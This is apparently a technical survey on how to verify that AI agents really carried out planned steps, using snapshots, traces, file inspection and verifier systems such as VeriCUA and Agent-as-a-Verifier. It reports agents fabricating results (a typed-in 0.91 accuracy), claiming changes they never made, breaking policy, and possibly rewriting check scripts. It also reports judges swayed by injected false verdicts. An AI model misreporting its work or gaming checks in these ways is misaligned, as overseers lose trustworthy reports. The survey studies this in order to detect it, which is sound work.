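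The starting snapshot is easy to take and very useful, because it shows which files, such as last year's summary, were already there. *Agent-Diff* (2026) scores agents on 224 tasks in business software by comparing the state before and after the run. But a comparison shows only that something changed, not who changed it, so if a colleague edits the spreadsheet during the run, the verifier credits or blames the agent. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* makes the same point about benchmarks. Judging by the final state works only if the evaluator controls the starting point and every way the state can change.

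### What the trace leaves out

A write that fails without an error message can look the same in the trace as a successful one. The charity's agent might run a script that saves the spreadsheet to the wrong folder and prints "done", or edit the spreadsheet in an open program and never save it. In both cases the trace shows the agent entering 60 totals, but the spreadsheet in the working directory is empty.

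The agent's report is even weaker evidence. In Microsoft's example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often an agent's run looks finished even though the data are wrong. Their test environment, ThinkingBox, gives the agent a request, tools and a small database, and a language model plays the customer or employee who made the request. The benchmark has 507 workflows in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. When the agent stops, a program compares the database with the one correct final version, and the run fails if any entry is wrong, missing or extra.

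The researchers took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and counted how many would have passed a cruder check.

| What the cruder check requires | Share of failed runs that pass |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the task done and asked no further question | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call to a tool that changes data | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

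A verifier that relied on all three signals would have passed two thirds of the failed runs. This is a strong argument against counting tool calls but a weaker one against using traces, because the checks accept any data-changing call, even one that changes the wrong record. A verifier that read the whole trace would probably have caught many more failures. Averaged over the models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an employee who could only read an admin panel asked for permission to edit it. The trace shows that the tool returned an error saying the employee already had access, but the agent announced that it had made the change.

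In other runs, every call succeeded but the result was wrong. One agent looked up a customer's payment history, found two extensions in the past year, the most that company policy allowed, and granted a third. A verifier could detect this error from the trace only if it also had the policy.

For 477 of the 507 workflows, the database check ignores what the agent told the user, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. That is reasonable for measuring outcomes, but if the plan included a step to inform the customer, the verifier also needs to see the message.

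### Observed and asserted evidence in VeriCUA

Two verifiers named VeriCUA check computer-using agents, which operate phones, desktop programs and websites through the screen. *VeriCUA* by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), from Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua University and other institutions, trains a small model to decide what to check and when to stop. *VeriCUA* by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, gives an existing model explicit rules about what counts as evidence. The Google system is the more useful guide to choosing sources of evidence.

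Google's VeriCUA first explores the phone or computer to find where the relevant program keeps its data. It then lists the requirements in the task's instructions and looks for evidence on each, using screenshots, file reads and database queries. The software that runs these checks labels every result as *attested* or *asserted*. Attested evidence is an observation of the device's state, such as the contents of a file or a screenshot taken after an action. Asserted evidence is the agent's account of what it did or meant to do, including its final message and its logged actions and reasoning. A screenshot taken before an action also counts only as asserted evidence of that action's effect.

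The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it can't accept a requirement on that basis alone. It also can't relabel a result. The software rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran.

By this rule, a trace contains both kinds of evidence. The command that opens invoice 17 is the agent's action, and the text it returns is an observation. For a step that only requires an action, such as running a test, the logged command is good evidence that the agent took that action if the surrounding software wrote the log and the agent could not edit it, but the command is poor evidence of what the action achieved.

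Each requirement gets one of three statuses, which correspond to the verdicts executed, not executed and undetermined:

- MET, if at least one attested observation of stored data, such as a file or a database entry, confirms it.
- UNMET, if two separate checks contradict it.
- UNKNOWN in all other cases.

The task succeeds if every mandatory requirement is MET and fails if any is UNMET. Otherwise the verifier abstains. Marking a requirement UNMET takes more evidence than marking it MET, which is sensible because a verifier that can't find a file may be looking in the wrong place. If it finds no euro amounts in the charity's spreadsheet, for example, it should search the other files before concluding that the agent skipped the conversion.

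Sun and colleagues tested the system on phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop programs (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), and took the reference labels from each benchmark's official checker. They compared it with a model that judged the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. The false-positive rate in the table is the rate of false accepts for whole tasks, meaning the share of failed runs that the verifier passed.

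| Environment | Verifier | False-positive rate | Successful runs accepted | Overall accuracy | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 100% | 82.4% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 100% | 73.4% |
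| | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 100% | 71.6% |
| | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 76.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Except in the last column, the researchers counted every abstention as a failure verdict. This lowers the false-positive rate, since abstaining on a failed run doesn't count as passing it. It also inflates overall accuracy when most runs fail. The ScienceBoard agent succeeded in 23.7% of its runs, so a verifier that marked every run as failed would have been right 76.3% of the time, making it more accurate than the screenshot judge and about as accurate as the generated script.

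Based on approximate counts derived from the published percentages, VeriCUA's false-positive rate on failed runs rises to about 9% on AndroidWorld, 17% on OSWorld and 8% on ScienceBoard when abstentions are excluded. The figures for successful runs change more. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA did not accept 16 of the 40 successful runs, but it appears to have wrongly failed only about three of them and abstained on the other 13. Counting every run outside the accepted 60% as a false reject would therefore greatly overstate how often the verifier fails successful runs.

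The AndroidWorld result comes from few cases. Another table in the paper gives 3 false positives among 41 failed runs, or 7.3%, slightly below the 7.7% in the main results. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 41 runs is about 3% to 19%. The OSWorld rate may be too high, because the researchers believe the official checker was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28 runs counted as false positives.

On AndroidWorld, letting VeriCUA read files and databases as well as the screen raised the share of cases it decided from 45% to 82%, and the share of successful runs it accepted from 57.6% to 87.9%. The number of false positives stayed at three. In one case, the task was to record a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and claimed success. The other two verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records. To check a requirement like this, a verifier needs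 the starting snapshot to tell which videos are new.

The benefit is smaller if the verifier has only a recording. VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, and a single call to the same underlying model was right on 87.0%. The gap was much larger on the 284 hardest recordings, 70.4% against 57.0%. On recorded web tasks, adding a text description of each page's elements to the screenshots raised the share of cases VeriCUA could decide from 33% to 75%. Accuracy stayed at 80.0%, because VeriCUA falls back on a quick first judgement when it can't decide from a recording.

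All of these results are about whether a task reached the right end state. VeriCUA's instructions forbid requirements about how the agent got there, so its error rates may not apply to checks of planned steps. The rules for evidence still apply, except that the verifier has to accept recorded tool results as proof of steps such as reading a document, because stored data can't show that those steps happened.

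### Checking after each step or at the end

A verifier can judge each step as the agent finishes it, or wait until the whole run is over. Checking during the run captures evidence before it disappears. It can also stop an early mistake from spoiling the steps that follow, which is why systems such as VeriMAP do it.

It takes more time and computation, though. On AndroidWorld, one pass of Google's VeriCUA took about 100 seconds and 39,200 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. At that rate, checking a 20-step plan after every step would take 33 minutes and almost 800,000 tokens. The actual totals should be lower because each check would cover only one step, but the verifier would still have to navigate the folder 20 times.

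Checking during the run can also change what the evaluator is measuring. If the agent learns that a step failed and repeats it, the final result shows what the agent and verifier can do together. Even if the agent never sees the verdicts, it may come across files that the verifier opened or moved.

For most evaluations, it is best to take a snapshot after every step and run the verifier once at the end. Copying a folder needs no language model and preserves values that later steps overwrite. It can be hard to tell when a step has ended, since agents merge steps and return to earlier ones. A simple solution is to take a snapshot after every action that changes a file and work out later which step it belonged to. File snapshots still miss edits that exist only in an open program and records held by an outside service, so the evaluator has to export those separately. The snapshots should be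 stored where the agent can't write.

The final state needs the same protection, because inspecting it can change it. Wang and colleagues had their verifier click through the live programs that the agent had left open. Because each click alters what the next check will find, they could attempt to verify each end state only once during training. Google's system saves a snapshot of the phone's state and lets the verifier use only a fixed list of read-only commands. Restoring the snapshot takes about 15 seconds, so several passes can start from the same state. On a set of difficult AndroidWorld cases, three combined passes over stored data agreed with the official checker about 81% of the time, and adding a pass that also looked at images raised agreement to 87%. Repeating the same kind of pass had helped only a little, so most of the gain came from adding a different kind of evidence.

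### Rebuilding earlier states from the trace

If nobody took snapshots during the run, the evaluator may be able to reconstruct them. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026), a simulated customer asks an agent to fill a shopping cart. The evaluator starts from the empty cart and applies the result of each successful tool call in order, which gives the cart's contents after every change. The paper calls this *state replay*.

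Suppose the customer wants two mugs and a kettle. The trace shows that the agent added two mugs, then a kettle, then another kettle. The final cart is wrong, but replay shows that it was correct until the agent made the third change. For the charity, replay could recover the foreign totals that the agent later converted, if the trace recorded each amount as the agent entered it.

The researchers also listed ten questions an evaluator might ask about a shopping run and worked out what evidence each one required. The final cart was enough to answer two. The trace, the target cart, the product catalogue and a record of why the run ended were together enough to answer seven. The other three also required information from the simulated customer, such as when the customer had first asked for an item. This analysis did not measure how accurately a verifier would use the evidence.

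Replay works well in the simulated shop because only the agent's tools can change the cart, each tool returns a structured result, and prices and stock never change. Replay is harder in a working directory, where a trace might contain only the line "python convert.py" and the word "done", which doesn't show which values the script changed. Replay also repeats any error in the record. If a tool reported a successful write that never reached the disk, the reconstructed spreadsheet will contain a value that the real one never had.

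Running the agent's commands again to fill such gaps is a different and riskier procedure. The script might fetch today's exchange rate instead of the one it fetched during the run, and a command that emailed a supplier would email the supplier again. Wang and colleagues warn that repeating an agent's actions may not lead to the same end state, and that the underlying data can differ even when screenshots are identical. For their evaluation, they kept only runs whose outcome stayed the same in six repetitions.

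An evaluator who relies on replay should at least compare the last reconstructed state with the real final state. If they differ, either the trace is incomplete or one of its results is false, and any verdict that depends on a reconstructed state should be "undetermined" until somebody finds the cause. If they match, the intermediate states are probably right, although the comparison would miss a failed write if a later step wrote over the same data.

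## Inspecting the working directory step by step

With the criteria written and the evidence saved, the verifier can start work. A constructed example shows what it does. A phone company gives an agent a file of 10,000 customer records, 240 of which are exact copies of others, and asks for a model that predicts which customers will cancel. The agent writes this plan:

1. Read the data dictionary, which explains the columns.
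2. Remove the 240 duplicates.
3. Train a model.
4. Evaluate the model on held-out data, meaning records it did not see in training, and save the result in metrics.json.
5. Run the project's tests.
6. Delete temporary files.

The agent never opens the dictionary. It removes the duplicates, sets aside 1,952 of the remaining 9,760 records and trains a model on the other 7,808. Instead of evaluating the model, it types an accuracy of 0.91 into metrics.json. It then runs the tests, deletes its temporary folder and reports that all six steps are done.

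### Preparing the copy

The evaluator first stops every process the agent started and freezes a copy of the working directory. Otherwise a training job that is still running could replace the model during the inspection. The copy also lets a second verifier, or a person, repeat any check on the same files.

The verifier gets read-only access to this copy, so that it can't damage the work it is judging, and a separate scratch folder for its own scripts. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets its verifier write throwaway tests in a temporary folder but instructs it not to edit, move or delete the agent's work. File permissions enforce this rule more safely than instructions, because a verifier can make mistakes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier for desktop tasks that opened a pop-up window by mistake and had to press Escape to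 get back. Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier system also cuts off network access during checks, so that a rerun can't fetch newer data.

The evaluator should keep other people's verdicts out of the verifier's instructions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) falsely told tool-using judges, in one sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the kind of task, this overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still failed the run. The effect was about half as large when the sentence appeared in the trace as one of the agent's own messages. It therefore makes sense for the verifier to inspect the files before it reads the agent's final report.

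### Files, reruns and the trace

The verifier starts by listing what changed between the starting snapshot and the frozen copy. In the example, the new files are clean.csv, train.csv, holdout.csv, train.py, model.pkl and metrics.json. The original data, the dictionary and the tests are unchanged. The verifier can use this list to rule out files that were already there and to catch an agent that rewrote the tests to make them pass. In their instructions, Zhang and colleagues treat such a list as a map that shows "WHERE to look, never what is TRUE". They also tell the verifier to look for required changes that are missing from the list.

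Next the verifier opens the files relevant to each step, because a file can have the right name and the wrong contents. It finds 9,760 rows in clean.csv. An agent that deleted 240 rows at random would have left the same number, so the verifier also checks that every distinct record in the original appears exactly once. The model file loads and makes predictions. The accuracy in metrics.json looks ordinary.

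To check the reported accuracy of 0.91, the verifier runs the saved model on the 1,952 held-out records. It gets 1,704 right, an accuracy of 0.873. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, gives its judge the same computing environment as the agent because some faults appear only when the judge recalculates a number. The judge repeats only calculations that need little compute, and only when a claim is suspicious and reading can't settle it. The verifier should also write its own evaluation script, since one left by the agent might simply print 0.91.

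A rerun is limited evidence of what the agent did. The verifier runs the project's 12 tests and they all pass, but they would pass whether or not the agent had run them.

Some steps leave no evidence in the files, so the verifier also compares the files with the trace. The trace contains the agent's test command and the output "12 passed". It also shows the agent creating a temporary folder and later deleting it. No tool result contains any text from the data dictionary, so if the trace is complete, the agent didn't read the dictionary. The command that created metrics.json has the number 0.91 typed into it, and no earlier command applied the model to the held-out records. If the agent had typed 0.873 instead, the rerun would have matched, and only the trace would have shown that the agent never ran the evaluation.

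A trace can also record an action that didn't have its intended effect. In the desktop example from *Agentic Reward Modeling*, the trace recorded the agent clicking a switch to turn on "Do Not Disturb". The verifier noticed a notification still on the screen, queried the system with shell commands and concluded that the task had failed.

| Step | What the agent did | Verdict from file existence | Verdict from contents and reruns | Verdict from files and trace |
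|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dictionary | Skipped it | Undetermined | Undetermined | Not executed |
| Remove duplicates | Did it | Executed | Executed | Executed |
| Train a model | Did it | Executed | Executed | Executed |
| Evaluate and save metrics | Typed a number | Executed (false accept) | Not executed | Not executed |
| Run the tests | Did it | Undetermined | Undetermined | Executed |
| Delete temporary files | Did it | Executed | Undetermined | Executed |

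For the last step, a check for leftover files finds none and passes the agent. A more careful check of the same files returns "undetermined", because they can't show whether there was ever anything to delete.

### Recording evidence and combining verdicts

For every verdict, the verifier records which file or action it examined, what it ran and what came back. The entry for the fourth step might read: "metrics.json has accuracy 0.91; model.pkl gets 1,704 of 1,952 records in holdout.csv right; action 31 in the trace writes the 0.91 as text." Somebody else can look up each item, which guards against a verifier that invents a check or approves a step without checking it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* requires line numbers, file names and exact values in its judge's documents, and an automatic checker penalises vague or recycled text.

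Systems differ in how they handle missing evidence. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work on large file collections, requires its judge to fail any criterion for which it can't find sufficient evidence. Under this rule, a verifier with only the files in the example would mark the reading, the tests and the deletion as not executed, and two of those three verdicts would be false rejects. Zhang and colleagues instruct the verifier to report "unverified" if it can't run the decisive check, which separates missing evidence from evidence of failure.

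The evaluator should publish the verdict for each step along with the total. The full inspection shows that the agent executed four of the six steps. Checking only whether files exist also gives a total of four, but it counts the step with false metrics and fails to count the tests. The total alone would not show this difference.

When a step depends on an earlier one and that dependency is broken, a count of executed steps should leave each verdict as it is and note the broken dependency beside it. If every later step is supposed to rely on the dictionary, an evaluator could argue that none of them counts and give a score of zero. That score may be a fair warning about the quality of the model, but it would be wrong as a count of executed steps, because the agent did train a model.

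### Agent-as-a-Judge, the 2024 original

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of sending one agent to inspect another's files. Its benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, each linked to the requirements it depends on. One task, generating images with hidden text, requires a script at a given path, images of a given resolution in a results folder, and some images that hide the word "FUTURE". Three coding agents, all built on GPT-4o, attempted the tasks, and three experts judged whether each agent had met each requirement. Any two experts disagreed on roughly 10–30% of these judgments, and the three then debated until they reached a consensus.

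The researchers first designed their judge with eight modules and got the best results with five:

- *Graph* maps the project's files and how they depend on one another.
- *Locate* finds the file or folder that a requirement refers to.
- *Read* opens files in 33 formats, including images and video.
- *Retrieve* pulls relevant passages from long texts such as the trace.
- *Ask* decides whether the agent met the requirement.

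They dropped a search module because the projects were too small to need it, a planning module because it was unstable, and a memory of earlier verdicts because one wrong verdict led to others. A verifier that judges a plan step by step has the same weakness if it carries its verdicts forward, so it is safer to judge each step without the earlier verdicts.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' consensus, in per cent.

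| Agent under evaluation | Requirements met, by consensus | Language model without tools or trace | Agent judge without trace | Agent judge with trace | Average single expert | Majority of three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8 | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| OpenHands | 42.9 | 60.4 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

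A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the consensus 78% of the time for MetaGPT and 57% for OpenHands, so the language model without tools was barely useful on OpenHands. The agent judge did about as well as a single expert, which is impressive because the experts helped form the consensus, but it never matched a majority vote of the three experts.

Most of the judge's advantage came from opening the right files. On OpenHands, the *ask* module alone agreed with the consensus 65% of the time. Adding the map of the project raised this to 76%, then reading files to 82%, and locating the relevant ones to 90%. The inspection took about two hours and $31, against 86.5 hours of expert time. But small errors add up over a whole task. For GPT-Pilot, the judge marked three of the 55 tasks as meeting every requirement, while the experts marked one.

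Later verifiers have overtaken this system. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists successors that check whether a web agent's sources support its answer (Mind2Web 2) or break a task into requirements before judging it (Auto-Eval Judge). The 90% figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the earlier evidence small and narrow, and test judges on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office programs. Judges with tools had an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than for judges that only read text. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of accepted runs that were really successes with the share of successes that the judge accepted. The judges with tools ran on two inexpensive models, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

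### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Agent-as-a-Verifier, which Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, adds strict rules about who may decide what. The system first rewrites the run as a set of claims and records which claims rely on which. In the phone company's case, the claims might include "clean.csv has no duplicates" and "the model is 91% accurate on held-out data". Each logged tool call also becomes a claim, tied to its log entry by a fingerprint computed from the entry's contents, so the agent's summary can't replace the log.

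Each claim then gets a list of required checks. A check specifies a condition, whether the task requires it, and the weakest kind of evidence that can settle whether it holds. Record evidence comes from the logged tool calls, and world evidence comes from inspecting the files as the agent left them. This resembles VeriCUA's distinction between observed and asserted evidence, except that record evidence includes the results the tools returned.

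Six language-model roles divide the work:

- The extractor lists the claims, before any check has run.
- The compiler writes the required checks.
- The critic looks for situations in which those checks would give the wrong answer.
- The oracle proposes a way to carry out each check.
- The executor runs it and saves the output.
- The judger reviews whether the check was adequate and the executor ran it faithfully.

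None of them can award a pass. An ordinary program computes the verdict on each claim from the reviewed results:

- REFUTED, if conclusive evidence contradicts a compulsory condition.
- VERIFIED, if the claim has at least one check and all its checks hold.
- PARTIAL, if every check that could run holds but at least one can't run in the copied environment.
- UNVERIFIED in all other cases, including a crash, a timeout or a malformed answer.

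The program ranks these from REFUTED, the weakest, through UNVERIFIED and PARTIAL to VERIFIED. If v₀(c) is the verdict on claim *c* from its own checks, and c₁, …, cₖ are the claims it relies on, the combined verdict is

v(c) = min(v₀(c), v(c₁), …, v(cₖ)).

A claim is therefore only as strong as its weakest support. If the agent argued that the model meets a 90% target because its accuracy is 91%, refuting the accuracy figure would also refute the argument about the target. The final result is exempt from this rule, because a flawed argument can accompany a correct result. The system judges the result against the task's requirements, and leaves it UNVERIFIED if all the evidence comes from the record.

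Sun and colleagues summarise the design with the rule that uncertainty "never becomes a pass". An evaluator can apply the design to a plan by treating VERIFIED as executed, REFUTED as not executed, and the other two verdicts as undetermined. For steps such as reading the dictionary, the evaluator would have to accept record evidence as sufficient. The weakest-link formula suits arguments better than plans, since skipping a step in a plan doesn't undo the steps after it.

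The researchers tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded runs for each task. The verifier ranked the five runs and got credit if a run that passed the benchmark's own tests ranked first or tied for first. On 53 tasks the five runs had all passed or all failed, so the ranking could not affect the score.

| Verifier | Credited, of the 36 tasks with mixed results | Credited, of all 89 tasks |
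|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, with GPT-5.6-luna | 30 | 80 |
| Scores from reading the trace, with GPT-5.6-luna | 24 | 74 |
| Scores from reading the trace, best published version, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Best possible | 36 | 86 |

The comparison with the same model suggests that inspecting files helps, but 36 tasks is a small sample, and giving credit for ties favours a system with only a few possible verdicts. Picking the best of five runs is also easier than judging each run correctly. A verifier that wrongly passed a failed run would still get credit if a successful run tied with it, so the results don't give a false-accept rate.

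In two of the six misses, the verifier passed a failed run because it had checked the agent's work against files the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image model that the sandbox couldn't run. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the misjudged cases with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra. It corrected some of the errors, but it still accepted a database "repair" based on the repaired database itself and rejected a valid program for importing a standard module that the task hadn't mentioned.

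In another case, the verifier found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast routine for a matrix calculation, and the benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. The executor tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the routine gave a wrong answer. The agent's own stress test had already turned up such a failure, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

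Such thoroughness is slow. Verifying a run took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three.

### Fixed scripts or an inspecting agent

Scripts written in advance take far less computing time. *Glite ARF* (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs up to twelve coding agents in parallel on a research project and checks their work with ordinary Python scripts. One script rejects changes outside the agent's own task folder. Another checks that metrics.json exists and has the right format. A wrapper records every command with its output, and a step can't count as complete while an expected command log is missing. In a 74-day project with 17,915 logged commands, the system's own scripts took about 1% of the running time.

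In the phone company's case, the format check would accept the typed 0.91. The logging rule would catch the missing evaluation, but only if somebody had specified in advance that this step needs a logged evaluation command. The scripts don't check whether a result makes sense. In an example from Philippov and colleagues, a prediction model's error was implausibly low, at 0.609, because four groups of input data contained information about the answers. A person recognised the problem, and the system's records then made it possible to find the cause within minutes. The corrected error was 0.802. The researchers also warn that an agent can rewrite the scripts, which are files in the same repository. They have not yet measured what share of faults the scripts catch.

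*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with a judging agent on 120 desktop tasks. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the agent matched it on 95. But the scripts read the programs' data directly, while the agent had only the trace and screenshots, in which a value in the wrong spreadsheet cell is easy to miss. An agent that could open the files might have closed much of the gap.

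The scripts also needed a good deal of repair first. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements between the scripts and a language model's verdict to errors in the scripts, and an automatic procedure fixed 68 of them. Before these repairs, the scripts agreed with people about 85% of the time, not far above the judging agent's 79%. They also excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because these required checks that no script could do reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

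An evaluator can combine the two. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated office tasks, uses code to check exact conditions, such as whether the agent sent one reply in a certain email thread. Language models judge whether the agent followed instructions and whether its message to the user is adequate. A run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. This makes false accepts less likely, but each extra check adds a chance of a false reject. For the phone company, a script could count rows and search the trace for the dictionary's text in every run, while the inspecting agent works out how to test whatever model it finds.

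### Whether the executing agent should see the verdicts

If the goal is a better result, the verifier should tell the executing agent what it found. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of prompting or checking agents, using seven coding models on tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. In the most effective designs, a separate model inspected the finished work and the agent then revised it. In one case, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in log files that contained an IP address, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The verifier tried a line with the date before the address and found that the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern.

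The study measured how many more tasks the agents solved, not how often the verifier's verdicts were right. One of its comparisons shows why more solved tasks may not mean accurate verdicts. In some designs, when the agent tried to finish, it received an automatic message that a verification had found the task incomplete, although nothing had been checked and the task may have been complete.

| What happened when the agent tried to finish | Gain on Terminal-Bench (percentage points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (percentage points) | Cost relative to no intervention |
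|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model inspected the work and reported its findings | 5.9–9.5 | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |
| The agent received an automatic rejection with no check behind it | 2.1–6.0 | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.76 times |
| The agent received a request to reread its changes | 0.7 | 0.5 | Not stated for this design |

On the software repairs, a baseless rejection helped almost as much as a real inspection, although it cost more. A verifier whose feedback raises the success rate may therefore be accurate, or may just be making the agent work longer. In the designs with a single inspection, the agent's revised version was final, and the verifier never checked it.

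Agents can also do harm when asked to recheck their work. After such a request, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a web server by publishing test pages on it. It left the pages there and failed a task that it had passed without the request.

Sun and colleagues also used their verifier to give the agent feedback. With this feedback, GPT-5.6-luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but took about ten times as long. They ran each task only once with the verifier and once without it. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it, so some of the difference is chance variation between runs.

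*From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work after each step and returns any objections to the agent for repair. The agent reads a machine-learning paper, writes a proposal for adapting its method and then turns the proposal into code. The verifier accepted 11 of 15 proposals at first and all 15 after up to three rounds of repair, which shows only that the agent eventually satisfied the verifier. In the code, the share of required parts present rose from 92% to 97%, but agreement with the proposal, the measure closest to plan adherence, rose only from 50% to 52%. The same model wrote and checked the work, so it may have missed its own errors.

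Such feedback would distort an evaluation of the executing agent alone. Suppose the phone company's verifier objects to the accuracy figure and the unread dictionary. The agent then evaluates the model, replaces 0.91 with 0.873 and opens the dictionary. It now scores six out of six, even though it read the explanation of the columns only after training the model. An evaluator who still wants to give feedback should take a snapshot of the working directory before giving any, and report the results from before and after the feedback separately.

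## When the verifier passes a step that was not carried out

False accepts usually happen because the verifier treats weak evidence as proof. A person can often find the weakness by reading the evidence the verifier recorded for its verdict.

### Weak evidence taken as proof

The simplest way for a verifier to wrongly pass a step is to believe the agent's own account. For example, the charity's agent writes that it read all 60 invoices, and the verifier marks the reading step as executed because of that claim. OverclaimBench shows how often such claims are false, and a change in the agent's account can sway a judge even when the agent's actions stay the same. The sign of this error is a verdict whose recorded evidence quotes the agent's messages but no file or tool result.

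The obvious remedy is to withhold the agent's report until the verifier has reached its verdicts, but the verifier loses some useful pointers, and the benefit may be modest. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of a critic, a separate model that reviews the agent's work. One derived its checks from the task alone, and the other also used the agent's assumptions and claims. With the task-only critic, agents solved 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more tasks in three of four comparisons and 2.2 points fewer in the fourth. These small differences could be due to chance, and the share of tasks solved is only an indirect measure of false accepts.

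A verifier can also pass a step because a file exists, without checking its contents. The phone company's metrics.json existed, for example, but held a made-up accuracy figure. Yang and colleagues found a subtler case in real coding sessions, where an agent edited a settings list but reported the edit as a change to the separate model card the user had asked about. A verifier that only confirmed that something had changed would have passed it. When a verifier makes this mistake, the evidence in its records consists of file names, sizes or directory listings. To avoid it, the verifier needs to open the file and test what it contains, which takes more time and sometimes requires special software.

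A careless verifier also credits the agent with files that existed before the run, such as last year's summary.pdf. Comparing snapshots from before and after the run exposes this error, because such a file is identical in both. The comparison takes little effort and seems to work well where the evaluator controls the data. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of computer-use agents, reports that a judge comparing the database before and after a run gave less noisy labels than one scoring the recorded actions.

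Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, go further with a rule for writing checks. They generate command-line tasks in several parts, and the checks for each part should fail in two situations. Let *e* be the state before the step, *e′* the state after an agent has done everything except the step's key action, and V(·) = 1 if the checks pass. Then the rule is

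V(*e*) = 0 and V(*e′*) = 0.

The check for the charity's conversion step must fail on the starting folder, so that old files cannot make it pass. It must also fail on a spreadsheet whose euro column repeats the unconverted amounts, which a weak check would accept. However, somebody has to construct *e′* for every step. Huang and colleagues use the rule only to guide the agent that writes the checks. They accept a task if its reference solution passes, and record separately how often the two conditions hold.

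A trace can also mislead the verifier if it contains a command that the agent only printed in a message, or one that ran but did not do what the step required. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that, after a tool error, created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate. The tool calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the trace could have passed the run, but a database check showed that the original event had not changed.

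A verdict that cites a command but not its effect is the sign of this mistake. The verifier should cite both the command's output and the file or record that changed. This adds a check to each step and may require access to an outside service. Checking the file or record matters most when nothing looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported explicit errors 91% of the time, but wrong values that looked plausible only 59% of the time.

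### Weak checks and long traces

Even a verifier that inspects the right file may test less than the criterion requires. For example, the criterion may require each of the 60 invoice numbers to appear beside an amount, while the verifier only counts 60 rows. In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent checking its own work inspected the files it had generated and counted their rows, but overlooked the required direction of a graph's edges. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that updated a form on a web page but left separate controls outside the form unchanged. The agent got the project to build, but a successful build could not reveal that the controls were unchanged.

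A reviewer can find such cases by comparing the recorded check with the criterion word by word. If the criterion includes "every" or "at the rate on the invoice date" and nothing in the check corresponds to it, the verdict is unsupported. The verifier can do some of this itself by writing down, before it opens the results, what observation would make each condition fail. This takes longer and can make the checks too strict.

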